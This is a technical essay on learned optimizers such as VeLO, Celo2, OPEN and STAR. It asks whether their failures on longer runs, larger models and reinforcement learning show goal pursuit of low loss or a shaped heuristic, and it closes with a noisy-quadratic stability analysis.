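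Under naive continue, the loss tended to diverge slowly for the rest of the run in the examples the team looked at. This directly tests whether VeLO preserves a low loss, because the model was already trained and very small changes would have kept it that way. VeLO also still had its loss record, including the lowest value of each running average, so its inputs could show that the loss was now above its best. There is no sign that its updates changed in response as the loss rose. These observations are more likely under a shaped heuristic than under limited pursuit of low loss.

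However, the last of the clock's nine numbers is about −0.76 at the announced end of a run, and it never went higher in meta-training. Under naive continue, it keeps rising. By twice the announced length, all nine numbers are almost exactly +1, so the clock has in effect stopped. A small neural network can easily produce bad outputs when its inputs leave their usual range.

Full reset often caused a large spike in the loss, followed by a slow and partial recovery. The Reset steps condition did better, even though it also set the clock back to zero. So something in the retained state offsets the effect of resetting the clock. This could be the loss record, which would support goal pursuit, but it could just as well be the gradient averages, which keep the steps at a sensible scale.

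"Increase steps" came close to matching a single run of 20,000 steps, which ended with the lower loss in 54% of cases. This is surprisingly good, because VeLO had also not been trained on the combination of a clock reading 40% and a model that has already been through the sharp drop at the end of a run. Evidently VeLO can improve a well-trained model if it has its own memory and a sensible clock. Limited pursuit predicts this, but so does a schedule that happens to take moderate steps at the 40% mark.

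### Taking over from another optimizer

Metz and colleagues also trained an image classifier with Adam for 8,000 steps and then switched to VeLO for 12,000. The loss spiked right after the switch and later came back down. It ended lower than when Adam continued the training, but higher than when VeLO trained a new classifier from random parameters for the same 12,000 steps.

The spike alone is weak evidence against the idea that VeLO aims at a low final loss. VeLO was meta-trained to minimize the final loss, and it reached a lower one than Adam. The comparison with the new classifier is stronger evidence, because an optimizer with that aim should be able to benefit from a head start. But partly trained models may be harder to improve for any optimizer that begins with large steps. Running Adam from the same starting point with VeLO's overall schedule of step sizes would help to check this.

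L3RS had the opposite problem. Kristiansen and colleagues meta-trained it only on pretrained models, where it outperformed competing optimizers, but it lost that advantage on a randomly initialized model. Both optimizers seem to have specialized in the starting points used in their meta-training. An optimizer that pursued a goal with limited skill would also have learned that skill from those starting points, so this result fits both explanations.

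### Was VeLO misled, or aiming at something else?

Someone who thinks that VeLO aims at low loss could say that these tests misled it. Every run in its meta-training began from random parameters, so the model was always untrained when the clock was at 0%, and large early steps work well on untrained models. VeLO would then take large steps after a reset because it "believes" that the model is new. Its inputs do little to correct this at first because they don't include how low the loss is. The clock would be a misleading marker, like those that Hill and colleagues describe in living things. The success of increase steps supports this view, since the clock was roughly right in that case.

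A false belief should weaken as evidence builds up against it. An untrained model's loss usually falls at the start, so a sudden rise suggests that something is wrong. But the slow recovery after the spike is only weak evidence that VeLO does not respond to this sign, because by then the spike has damaged the model, and treating a damaged model like a new one may be reasonable.

Naive continue is harder to explain as a mistaken belief. VeLO had its memory and its loss record, the damage built up slowly, and another experiment shows that VeLO can respond to a rising loss. Metz and colleagues trained an image classifier with VeLO but gave VeLO the validation loss as input instead of the training loss. The training curves looked normal at first. When the classifier began to overfit, the validation loss rose while the training loss kept falling, and VeLO took smaller steps, even though its gradients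 still came from the training data and meta-training had not used validation loss.

This result comes from a single task, but it bears on two of the diagnostic questions. VeLO takes smaller steps when its inputs show a rising loss, at least while the clock is in its normal range. This is some evidence of goal pursuit, though a learned reflex would produce the same behavior. Because VeLO can make this correction, inability is also a weaker explanation for the naive continue result.

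A false belief about time or the starting model also cannot explain the collapse to 4%, because the clock was accurate and the starting model was familiar.

The nearby goal, low loss at the announced last step, explains a different set of failures. It fits the slow divergence under naive continue, which began after the announced end. It is also consistent with a spike after a takeover if the loss came down by that step. But it does not explain why VeLO did badly at the announced last step on the graph network, or why the new instance did badly there on the photographs of places. To cover those cases, we would have to add that the optimizer pursues this goal incompetently on long runs.

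A shaped heuristic gives the same explanation for all of these failures, which is that the rule works for the combinations of clock, run length and starting model that meta-training covered and becomes unreliable elsewhere. That counts in its favor, but perhaps only slightly, because nearly any failure under unfamiliar conditions would fit this explanation. The naive continuation and the collapse to 4% are more useful evidence, since doing almost nothing would probably have been enough to avoid both failures.

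### A test with a false clock

An experiment could separate these explanations by making the clock false while keeping the loss signal accurate. Suppose researchers save a 20,000-step VeLO run at step 16,000, when the clock reads 80%, and restart it as three copies with the same parameters and internal state. The first copy continues normally. In the second, the researchers set the clock back to 5% but don't change the loss inputs. In the third, they also set the clock back to 5%, but replace the loss inputs with those recorded from the first copy, where the loss presumably keeps falling.

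If the false clock leads to larger steps, the loss in the second copy will probably rise. An optimizer that aimed at low loss but had a false belief about time should then start taking smaller steps in the second copy than in the third, because only the second copy's inputs show the rise. If the steps stayed about the same size in both, the loss record would not be counteracting the clock, and it would be misleading to speak of a belief, because evidence would not change it. The researchers would also need to rerun the second copy with every step cut to, for example, a tenth of its size, to confirm that smaller steps would have kept the loss low.

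An optimizer with the nearby goal might let the loss rise for a while, so the researchers should test for that goal by measuring the loss when the false clock reaches 100%. The test would be more demanding if they restarted the clock at 0% and announced only 200 more steps, the shortest run in VeLO's meta-training. A burst of large steps would then leave little time to recover, so an optimizer that aimed at low loss on the last step should avoid the burst or quickly reverse it. A heuristic that followed the clock would go through its usual warm-up and finish with a worse model than it started with.

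Metz and colleagues have already run experiments similar to parts of this one. In one, they fed VeLO the validation loss, which made its loss signal misleading but left its clock accurate. In another, they reset the step counter on a trained model, so the clock read 0% while the loss signal was accurate and VeLO's memory was intact. They compared final losses for the reset runs, and the step sizes from those runs would show whether the loss record ever influenced VeLO more than the clock did.

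## Tests on larger models and unfamiliar architectures

A learned optimizer can also fail on a run of ordinary length from random parameters if the optimizee is unlike those in its meta-training. In one of the earliest reported cases, changing a single function in a tiny network caused the failure.

### A different activation function

Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained one of their optimizers on a network that classified handwritten digits with a single hidden layer of 20 units. Each unit applied the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The optimizer still beat hand-designed ones on a network with 40 hidden units and on one with two hidden layers. But it failed on a network that used ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers concluded that ReLU made the dynamics of training too different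 for the optimizer to work.

*Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2017) tested the same design again, applying a version meta-trained on a two-layer logistic network to a ReLU network and a small convolutional network, both classifying the same kind of digits. The optimizer did badly on both. Neither network was especially hard to train, since Adam and RMSProp, an older relative of Adam, trained both well.

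Replacing the activation function changes the gradients even if the data and the weights stay the same. Backpropagation computes a weight's gradient by multiplying several factors, which include the slope of the activation function at each unit between that weight and the output. For the logistic function σ, the slope is

σ′(x) = σ(x) × (1 − σ(x))

The slope of the logistic function never exceeds 0.25 and, as *Tricks from Deep Learning* (2016) points out, it goes to zero when the input is large. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input. With an input of 5, the logistic slope is 0.0066, so the gradient in the ReLU network would be about 150 times as large if nothing else differed. For negative inputs, ReLU has a slope of 0, which makes the gradient exactly zero. ReLU outputs also have no upper limit, which can make the gradients of the next layer's weights larger still.

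The larger gradients probably did not overwhelm the optimizer. Andrychowicz and colleagues fed it the logarithm of each gradient's size, divided by 10, so a gradient 150 times as large raises the input by only about 0.5. More plausibly, meta-training had fitted the optimizer's step sizes to the way gradients change while a logistic network trains. The team also meta-trained a similar optimizer on a ReLU network, using separate LSTMs for convolutional and fully connected layers. It trained that network faster than the hand-designed optimizers did. The first optimizer's meta-training included no ReLU networks, so a limited pursuer with the same meta-training would also have had no experience of them.

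Changing the task can affect a learned optimizer less than changing the activation function. *Learning Gradient Descent* (2017) describes an optimizer meta-trained on a logistic network that also worked on an LSTM predicting the next value of a noisy sine wave. The paper suggests this may be because LSTMs contain logistic functions.

Wichrowska and colleagues meta-trained their optimizer only on small mathematical problems, such as quadratic bowls and standard two-dimensional test functions, some with noisy or mostly missing gradients. Although meta-training included no neural networks, the optimizer performed about as well as Adam and RMSProp on both digit networks. They had rescaled the gradients it received and made it adjust its step size relative to earlier steps. They also started each meta-training run with a random learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², so that it could not memorize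 one schedule. On two much larger image classifiers, it kept pace with tuned hand-designed optimizers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps and then stopped making progress.

### Unfamiliar tasks that VeLO handles

VeLO's meta-training included ReLU and ten other activation functions, so a change of activation function was no longer much of a distribution shift. Metz and colleagues tested it on several kinds of model that its meta-training had not included:

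- **NeRF** models represent a 3D scene so that a computer can draw it from new viewpoints. On two scenes, VeLO beat hand-designed optimizers with tuned learning rates. It did about as well as NAdamW, a variant of Adam, with the best of 1,000 combinations of settings.
- **MLP-Mixer** models classify images without the convolutions or attention that most image classifiers use. The results on two small versions were similar.
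- **Faster R-CNN** finds and labels objects in photographs. VeLO reached a lower training loss than SGD with its usual learning-rate schedule.

VeLO also did well on speech recognition and German-to-English translation, neither of which was in its meta-training. On translation, it beat all 20 versions of Adam that the team tried at first, but lost when they tried 100. But Rezk and colleagues conclude from their own tests that VeLO doesn't reduce training loss faster than competing optimizers.

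VeLO had mixed results on graph networks. When Metz and colleagues used it to train one to predict the properties of molecules, it ranked around the middle of the 20 Adam runs, its worst result on the six MLCommons tasks they tried. They suggest that the task was too unlike anything in meta-training. But the crystal-energy network was just as unfamiliar, and VeLO trained it far faster than Adam on all but very long runs. The difference may partly be due to Adam's setup, which included tuned weight decay and a learning rate that rose and then decayed on the molecules, but only a tuned constant learning rate on the crystals.

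Conversely, VeLO struggled to train other learned optimizers, even though its meta-training had included such tasks. So the novelty of a type of task is a poor predictor of whether VeLO will fail at it.

The newer optimizer in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* also worked on graph networks it had not trained before. On an unfamiliar transformer for classifying images, it reached higher test accuracy than Adam. (Transformers are the architecture behind most language models.)

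### Larger models

Model size is a better guide to when VeLO falls behind. It does so above roughly 500 million parameters, far beyond its meta-training, in which only a few tasks had even 5% as many. The table combines Metz and colleagues' results with more recent ones.

| Optimizee | Parameters | Result with VeLO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 86 million | 78.4% accuracy, against 77.2% for Adam | Janson and colleagues |
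| Language model | 100 million | Many runs diverged until the team added weight decay | Metz and colleagues |
| Language model | 300 million | About as good as tuned Adafactor | Metz and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 300 million | Began to fall behind tuned Adam | Metz and colleagues |
| Language model | 355 million | Final loss of 2.89, against 2.91 for Adam | Janson and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 650 million | Clearly behind tuned Adam | Metz and colleagues |
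| Language model | 1.3 billion | Failed to generalize, and did worse than Celo2 | Moudgil and colleagues |
| Language model | 8 billion | Unstable, and worse than untuned Adafactor | Metz and colleagues |

VeLO's failure on the larger vision transformers was mild. It had no tuning, and it fell behind an Adam baseline whose settings Google's researchers had been adjusting by hand for more than a year. On smaller vision transformers, VeLO matched or beat the same baseline.

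The failure on the 8-billion-parameter model was more serious, although Metz and colleagues report only one run. VeLO processed four times as much data per step as Adafactor and still trailed it after the same number of steps. Adding weight decay did not stabilize VeLO.

More recent learned optimizers can still work on models far larger than those used in meta-training. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo2 on tiny image classifiers, then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times as many as the classifiers had. Celo2 remained stable and was competitive with well-tuned AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Huang and colleagues improved Celo2's meta-training and got better results at this size, although Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer, still reached the lowest loss.

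Celo2's designers rescale the output of its neural network, and its users choose the learning rate, usually after trying several. VeLO has to set its own step sizes without this help, so Celo2's success is weak evidence that it pursues low loss more competently than VeLO does.

### Growing activations

Metz and colleagues traced the divergence on the 100-million-parameter language model to its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. VeLO let the weights grow, so the activations kept growing until they were too large for the computer to handle precisely. The researchers think this probably happened because the model and its training were so much larger than anything in VeLO's meta-training.

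VeLO's design may have contributed, because its steps are proportional to the overall size of the tensor it is updating. If each step makes the weights 0.1% larger, they will be 1.001⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 148, times their original size after 5,000 steps. If each step instead added 0.1% of their original size, they would be only 6 times as large. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how slight growth at each step can be harmless in a short run and become a problem in a longer one.

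The loss may also have looked normal as the weights grew, until the numerical errors began. The model rescaled its activations before each layer used them, which can cancel much of the effect of larger weights on its predictions.

Metz and colleagues fixed the problem by adding weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. They added a penalty to the loss based on the squared size of the weights, with a strength of 10⁻⁶. The penalty's gradient is proportional to each weight, so a weight of 100 is pulled a thousand times as strongly as a weight of 0.1. VeLO then trained the model stably and beat Adafactor with a tuned learning rate, except when batches were very large.

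This kind of growth does not always happen at that size. VeLO trained the 355-million-parameter language model without weight decay, and Janson and colleagues found little benefit from adding it. Their run used half as much text, so drift may have had less time to build up.

### Is it scale or difficulty?

VeLO can fail on easy problems while succeeding on hard ones, at least if we judge difficulty by how other optimizers do. Someone with limited skill usually fails on the hard problems first. In Metz and colleagues' benchmark, only VeLO and an extensively tuned NAdamW succeeded in training a small network with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Yet on the 8-billion-parameter model, VeLO did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer.

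This suggests a heuristic, shaped by meta-training, that works only within a familiar range of numbers. On this view, VeLO handled NeRF, a new task, because the gradients were similar enough to familiar ones. It had trouble with large language models, even though its meta-training had included small ones, because the numbers fell outside that range.

A defender of limited pursuit could reply that VeLO can't respond to differences that its inputs don't show. A person who wants to keep an oven at the right temperature will also fail if the thermometer stops at 100 degrees. VeLO's inputs do have limits of this kind. Its LSTM receives several statistics about the gradients of each tensor, and Metz and colleagues transform each statistic x as follows:

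input = ln(10⁻⁸ + |10x|), limited to the range from −5 to 5

One of these statistics is the average squared gradient. The optimizer receives an input of −5 whenever this average is below about 0.00067, which corresponds to a typical gradient of about 0.026. Typical gradients of 0.01 and 0.0001 therefore produce the same input, although one is a hundred times as large as the other. Small networks can also have gradients below this limit, so inputs of −5 may have been common in meta-training. Still, an optimizer with these inputs could aim at low loss and be unable to detect that a model's gradients were unusually small.

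Researchers could test the effect of numerical scale separately from model size by multiplying a small model's loss by 0.01. Every gradient would then be a hundred times smaller, but the best parameters would stay the same and the task would be no harder. If VeLO failed on the rescaled task, that would show that a change in numerical scale alone can cause a failure. Like other tests of scale, though, this wouldn't show whether VeLO has a goal.

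The reply works quite well for the growing activations. VeLO receives some weight statistics, which might have shown that the weights were growing, but it does not receive the activations or any warning that they are near a numerical limit. If the loss also looked normal, an optimizer that aimed at low loss would have had little reason to change course. The success of weight decay doesn't favor either explanation, because the penalty changed the gradients, and both a heuristic and a limited pursuer of low loss would respond to the changed gradients.

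The instability at 8 billion parameters is harder to explain with saturated gradient inputs. They might explain why VeLO took bad steps at first, but not why it failed to correct them once the loss rose. VeLO's loss inputs can show a rise at any model size, and VeLO can respond with smaller steps, as it did in the validation-loss experiment.

However, the software for this run made VeLO update each layer independently, without the signal that its LSTM copies normally share. Each copy had information about the rising overall loss but not about the other layers. The missing signal can't be the whole explanation, because VeLO trained the 300-million-parameter language model well without it, but coordination may matter more in a model with twice as many layers. The published results also show only the loss and not VeLO's step sizes, so VeLO may have adjusted them to bring the loss down and failed.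 The run is evidence for a shaped heuristic, but weaker evidence than the collapse to 4% accuracy on longer runs, where the model was familiar and VeLO's design was intact.

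## Tests on reinforcement learning

In the tests on longer runs and larger models, the training data were fixed and a lower loss usually meant a better model. Neither is true in reinforcement learning (RL). An RL agent acts in an environment and collects rewards. Training adjusts its policy, the network that chooses its actions, to increase its return, the total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The optimizer still receives gradients and outputs parameter changes, but the gradients come from a loss that is only a proxy for the return.

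### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher return

In the simplest RL methods, the loss is an average over the actions the agent has just taken. Each action contributes the negative of its log probability multiplied by the return that followed. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of an RL tutorial, points out that this is not a loss in the usual sense, because the data must come from the current policy and so depend on the parameters, and because the loss doesn't measure performance.

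Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, one worth 1 point and the other worth nothing, and picks the good one with probability p. Its average return is p. A fraction p of its recent actions earned a point, so on average

loss = −p × ln(p)

When p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the return triples, but the loss also rises, from 0.23 to 0.36. The gradient still points toward a higher return because the algorithm computes it while holding the collected data fixed. For data collected at p = 0.1, a new policy that picks the good action with probability q has a loss of −0.1 × ln(q), which falls as q rises. Each update lowers the loss on the old data, but the loss on the next batch can be higher.

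The main tests of learned optimizers use a more elaborate method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes several updates on each batch of data. For each action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. Let A be its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the old policy's average from the same situation. PPO tries to raise the average of

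min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" limits r to the given range. With ε = 0.2, there is no benefit in making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before. The full loss also includes the errors of a value network, which predicts returns, and a bonus for acting randomly.

Before the first update on a batch, r is 1 for every action, so the expression above is the average advantage. That average is about zero because the advantage compares each action with the policy's own average. This part of the loss therefore starts near zero on every batch, whether the agent plays badly or well.

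*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that a surrogate objective like the one in PPO indicates the true reward only while the new policy stays close to the old one. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) reports that the surrogate becomes much less predictive of reward as training progresses, at least with the amounts of data people normally use. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) used 200,000 samples per agent to map how the PPO loss and the reward vary with the agent's parameters, and the two maps looked very different.

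### VeLO and the simulated ant

Metz and colleagues tested VeLO far outside its meta-training by using it to train an RL agent, which it had never done. In the task, called Ant, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward roughly in proportion to how far it moves to the right. With PPO gradients, VeLO trained the robot to walk, but the robot earned considerably less reward than with Adam at its default settings. With gradients from evolution strategies, based on the rewards of slightly perturbed policies, the robot learned only to stand in place.

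The second result is more informative because evolution strategies work on the reward directly, so there is no separate loss that VeLO might have lowered while the reward stayed poor. VeLO's meta-training also included gradients from evolution strategies, in about 8% of tasks.

The robot does not move at the start of training, and Metz and colleagues describe standing still as a local minimum, where small changes to the policy bring no improvement. A system that aimed at a better result might try much larger steps. VeLO can take such steps, since its step sizes differ by up to six orders of magnitude between tasks and between layers. So the failure is some evidence that VeLO doesn't try other means when one stops working, as a system pursuing a goal might. But the loss would also stop falling once VeLO had solved a task, and its inputs don't show how low the loss is. Its clock would show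 that most of the run remained, but not whether any improvement was possible.

The PPO result is harder to interpret because Metz and colleagues report the reward but not the PPO loss. VeLO may have failed to lower the loss, or it may have lowered the loss without raising the reward much.

### Changing gradients and a vicious spiral

In *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) investigated why learned optimizers do badly in RL. They recorded the gradients while using RMSProp to train an agent in a gridworld, a simple game in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. At the start of training, the gradient sizes clustered around two values. In the middle, most were near 0.001, and by the end many were zero.

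Gradients change during supervised learning too, so the researchers trained a nearly identical network to classify handwritten digits. For both networks, they measured how far the distribution of gradients at each stage was from the distribution over the whole run. The distance was 1.6 to 1.8 times as large for the RL agent as for the classifier at the start and in the middle, and almost five times as large at the end. Larger gradients alone would have increased the distance by the same factor at every stage, so the RL agent's gradients do seem to change more than the classifier's late in training.

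The value network also has to learn from moving targets. Its target for each situation is

target = reward + γ × (predicted return from the next situation)

where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 and a prediction of 10, the target is 10.9. If training later raises the prediction to 20, the target for the same event becomes 20.8. The correct label for a picture of a 2, by contrast, never changes. Moving targets also cause trouble for Adam, so they are not a special weakness of learned optimizers.

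Meta-training on RL tasks creates what Lan and colleagues call a vicious spiral. A poor optimizer produces a poor policy, which collects poor data, which give a noisy signal for improving the optimizer. VeLO's parameters were already fixed, so the full spiral can't explain its failure, but part of it can occur within a single run, as bad updates lead to bad data and then to less useful gradients. An optimizer that aimed at low loss would also depend on the data its policy collected.

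Learned optimizers can also fail at RL without distribution shift. Lan and colleagues meta-trained several designs on one RL task at a time and tested them on that same task. The 2016 design by Andrychowicz and colleagues failed on all four tasks. The more recent STAR did well on two, failed on the gridworld and collapsed late in training on Humanoid, another simulated robot. The first premise of the argument from failure is that the optimizer reliably lowers the loss in its meta-training conditions, so the argument doesn't apply to an optimizer that never worked there.

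### Optimizers built for reinforcement learning

Lan and colleagues' own optimizer, Optim4RL, restricts what meta-training can learn. One small recurrent network receives the gradient g and outputs a number o₁, and another receives g² and outputs o₂. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

change = −α × sign(g) × exp(o₁) / √exp(o₂)

The exponentials are always positive, so every weight moves against its current gradient and the networks control only the size of the step. The optimizer failed on all four tasks when the update was instead −α × (a × g + b), with a and b output by a recurrent network.

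Optim4RL was also meta-trained on many agents in parallel, each at a different stage, so that it always received gradients from early, middle and late training. Staggering the agents in this way raised the average return on Ant from 5,038 to 6,421. After meta-training on just six gridworlds, Optim4RL was competitive with Adam on four simulated physics tasks and well ahead of VeLO's published result on Ant.

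Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, take nearly the opposite approach. They object that Optim4RL doesn't consistently beat hand-designed optimizers and needs expensive tuning. Their optimizer, OPEN, has more inputs and more freedom, aimed at three difficulties:

- **Non-stationarity**, the constant change in data and targets. OPEN receives one clock for the whole run and another for its progress through the current batch.
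- **Plasticity loss**, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn new things. OPEN receives the position of each layer and a measure of how inactive each neuron has become.
- **Exploration**, trying actions that don't yet look promising. OPEN can add random noise to the policy's parameters, and meta-training determines how the amount of noise depends on its inputs.

Meta-training selected the learned optimizer OPEN only for the final return of the agents it trained. When OPEN learned to train agents on four small arcade games, it was the only optimizer in the comparison, which included VeLO, to beat Adam on aggregate. In a separate experiment, removing OPEN's measure of inactive neurons drastically reduced the return.

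OPEN's use of noise looks a little like trying other means to a goal. Goldie and colleagues tested it on Deep Sea, a game in which each move to the right carries a small penalty but moving right every time earns a large reward. At first the gradient favors moving left. On large boards, a version of OPEN with learned noise did better than one without, and it added more noise as boards got larger, although it had no input for board size. On small boards the noise slightly reduced performance, perhaps because OPEN kept exploring after the agent had found the best strategy. OPEN's inputs include neither the loss nor the reward, so this continued exploration would be a case of missing information. The results also show that selection can produce apparently purposeful exploration in a rule that has no direct information about whether the exploration worked.

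More freedom can also make a learned optimizer overfit. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared OPEN with update rules that a language model proposed as code, starting from Adam. OPEN did well on the games it was meta-trained on, but the language model's best rule did better in unfamiliar environments. That rule was very similar to Adam and used a learning rate that the researchers had tuned for Adam in each environment.

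### Celo2 and VeLO on Atari games

Goldie and colleagues argued in their first paper that optimizers like VeLO would do badly in RL even if their meta-training included it, because they have no way to target its particular difficulties. A 2026 result suggests that a learned optimizer can do well in RL without meta-training on it or special inputs for it. Moudgil and colleagues used PPO to train agents on Asterix, Freeway and Space Invaders, with 10 million steps on each. Celo2, which was meta-trained only on classifying 8-by-8-pixel images, performed on par with a well-tuned AdamW, while VeLO stagnated at a much lower return.

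The comparison gave Celo2 some advantage, because the researchers tried seven learning rates for it on each game and reported the best result, while VeLO ran without tuning.

| Optimizer | Meta-training | Receives loss or reward? | Result in RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Many small tasks, none of them RL | Loss | Below Adam on Ant and far below AdamW on Atari games |
| Optim4RL | Six gridworlds | Neither | Competitive with Adam on four physics tasks |
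| OPEN | Four arcade games | Neither | Better than Adam on aggregate on those games |
| Celo2 | Four image tasks | Neither | On par with tuned AdamW on three Atari games |

Of the four learned optimizers, only VeLO receives any direct information about the loss, and it had the worst results. The designs differ in too many other ways for this to show that the loss input caused the poor results, but success in RL doesn't depend on monitoring the loss.

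### Failing at the loss or at the return

If VeLO's supposed goal is low training loss, a poor return is weak evidence that it lacks that goal. In the example with two actions, the loss is zero whether the agent always picks the good action or never does. Starting from p = 0.1, picking the good action less often would immediately lower the measured loss. A system that aimed only at a low measured loss might therefore train a terrible agent, while SGD, which follows the gradient, would train a good one. There is no sign that VeLO did anything like this.

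It would be strange to expect VeLO to have high return as a goal, since its meta-training included no RL rewards and none of its inputs measure them when it serves as the optimizer in PPO.

Researchers could find out which kind of failure occurred by saving a batch of PPO data and measuring the loss on it before and after VeLO's updates, then doing the same with Adam from the same starting point. If VeLO lowered the loss about as much as Adam on every batch but the return was still worse, the poor return would be almost no evidence against the idea that VeLO pursues low loss. If VeLO barely lowered the loss on a fixed batch, it would be failing at something much closer to what meta-training selected it for.

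VeLO's record of the loss may also have been misleading on the Atari games. VeLO can take smaller steps when the loss rises, as it did in the validation-loss experiment, and the PPO loss can rise while the agent improves, for instance because larger returns can lead to larger errors in the value network. VeLO might then slow down just when training was going well. Researchers could check this by replacing its loss input with the negative of the agent's return. If the agents then learned much better, the original stagnation would partly be a response to a misleading input, whether that response came from limited goal pursuit or a learned reflex.

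### What Celo2's success changes

VeLO's failure in RL is poor evidence that it only follows habits from supervised learning and lacks a real goal that would make it adapt. An optimizer can evidently do well on these games without pursuing a goal. Celo2 kept up with AdamW, which is a fixed formula, even though Celo2 is a less likely candidate for goal pursuit than VeLO. It receives neither the loss nor a clock, and its meta-training was far narrower.

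Celo2's success also weakens one defense of VeLO, that RL is too unfamiliar for any optimizer without experience of it. The remaining difference may be due largely to step size. On Space Invaders, Celo2 became unstable and its return fell at the highest learning rate Moudgil and colleagues tried, because its steps were too large, as with SGD in the steep bowl. A fairer comparison would multiply all of VeLO's steps by a constant and choose the best of seven values for each game, as the researchers did for Celo2. If that removed most of the difference, VeLO's poor results would be mainly a calibration failure and would be weak evidence about its goals.

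## Mathematical analysis of instability beyond the training horizon

Some of VeLO's failures built up slowly, such as the divergence after the announced end of a run and the growing weights in a language model. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* (Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2022) uses a simple mathematical model to analyze how an update rule can become unstable in this way.

### The noisy quadratic model

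The model replaces the optimizee's loss with a bowl. Unlike the one-parameter bowl used earlier for SGD, it can have many parameters, and its lowest point moves at random from step to step. This imitates the noise that comes from training on small random batches of data. The loss at step t is

ℓ(t) = ½ × (φ(t) − ξ(t))ᵀ H (φ(t) − ξ(t))

where φ(t) is the list of parameters and ξ(t) is the random position of the lowest point, which is zero on average. H is the curvature, a matrix that describes how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move in each direction. A narrow, steep-sided bowl has high curvature.

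The optimizer in the model has two parts. One is an ordinary gradient step of size α, which Harrison and colleagues call the nominal term. The other is a matrix P, which meta-training adjusts:

φ(t+1) = φ(t) − (αI + P) × gradient

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The gradient is H(φ(t) − ξ(t)), and substituting it gives

φ(t+1) = A φ(t) + (I − A) ξ(t), with A = I − (αI + P)H

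Apart from the noise, every step multiplies the parameters by the same matrix A. A has certain directions in which it only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the factor for each direction is called an eigenvalue. After t steps, A has multiplied the part of φ along each such direction by its eigenvalue to the power t. If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, all the parts shrink toward the bottom of the bowl, and the expected loss stays bounded even with noise. If any eigenvalue has a magnitude above 1, the part along its direction grows exponentially, and the expected loss increases without limit as runs get longer.

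### A flaw that a 2,000-step run hides

An example with two parameters shows how long instability can take to matter. Suppose there is no noise or nominal term, the curvature is 1 in both directions (H = I), and the parameters start at φ = (1, 0.01). Suppose also that meta-training has produced a P that multiplies the first parameter by 0.9 and the second by 1.001 at every step, so the rule takes tiny steps uphill in the second direction.

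| Step | First parameter | Second parameter | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 65 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.00006 |
| 2,000 | Almost 0 | 0.074 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | Almost 0 | 219 | 24,000 |

The loss reaches its minimum at about step 65, then rises so slowly that at step 2,000 it is still less than 1% of its starting value.

If the meta-loss were the average loss over 2,000 steps, changing the second multiplier to 0.999 would lower it by only about 0.0007. Changing the first multiplier from 0.9 to 0.8, which speeds up convergence in the first direction, would lower it by nearly as much. The meta-loss therefore barely distinguishes a minor improvement from a change that prevents very large losses on longer runs. With the second multiplier unchanged, the average loss over 10,000 steps would be about 1,200, almost all of it due to that multiplier.

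Sufficiently precise meta-training could still remove the flaw in such a small problem, but noise makes this harder. In the two-parameter experiments by Harrison and colleagues, the position of the lowest point had a variance of 1 in each direction. With that noise, the expected loss in this example would be about 1.04 at step 2,000, and the flaw would account for less than 0.02 of it.

Longer meta-training runs would expose the flaw, but when A is unstable, the meta-gradient also grows exponentially with the length of the run. In the example, the derivative of the final loss with respect to the second multiplier is about 11 at step 2,000 and 480 million at step 10,000. *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (2020) proves that if the meta-loss is the final loss, meta-gradients can explode or vanish even when meta-training only tunes the step size for gradient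 descent on a fixed bowl. Taking the logarithm of the final loss and dividing by the number of steps keeps the meta-gradient manageable. Huang and colleagues add that when a run diverges, the huge meta-gradients can disturb later meta-training even if the loss recovers.

### Theorem 1 and the nominal term

Adding a nominal term with α = 0.002 to the example subtracts 0.002 from both multipliers. The first becomes 0.898 and the second 0.999, so both parameters now shrink, and by step 10,000 the loss is about 10⁻¹³.

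Harrison and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this. It applies to bowls that curve upward in every direction, and it is easiest to state for a symmetric P, in which the gradient in one direction affects the step in another exactly as much as the reverse. No eigenvalue of A then has a magnitude above 1 if

−α ≤ smallest eigenvalue of P

largest eigenvalue of P ≤ 2 ÷ (largest eigenvalue of H) − α

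The first condition lets the learned part push uphill in some directions, but never harder than the nominal term pushes downhill. In the example, the smallest eigenvalue of P is −0.001, which violates the condition when α is 0 and satisfies it when α is 0.002. The second condition prevents overshooting, which was SGD's problem in the steep bowl. Together, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They allow the borderline case of an eigenvalue of exactly 1, where the parameters neither settle nor diverge.

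Because α appears in both conditions, a larger α gives more protection against uphill steps but leaves less room before the optimizer overshoots. If the bowl in the example had a third direction with a curvature of 1,200, the nominal term alone would multiply that parameter by 1 − 0.002 × 1,200 = −1.4 at every step, so the parameter would diverge. Dividing the steps by the square root of the curvature, which is roughly what Adam does, relaxes the second condition when the largest curvature is above 1. Harrison and colleagues built these ideas into an optimizer called STAR, which stayed stable on runs far longer than those in its meta-training.

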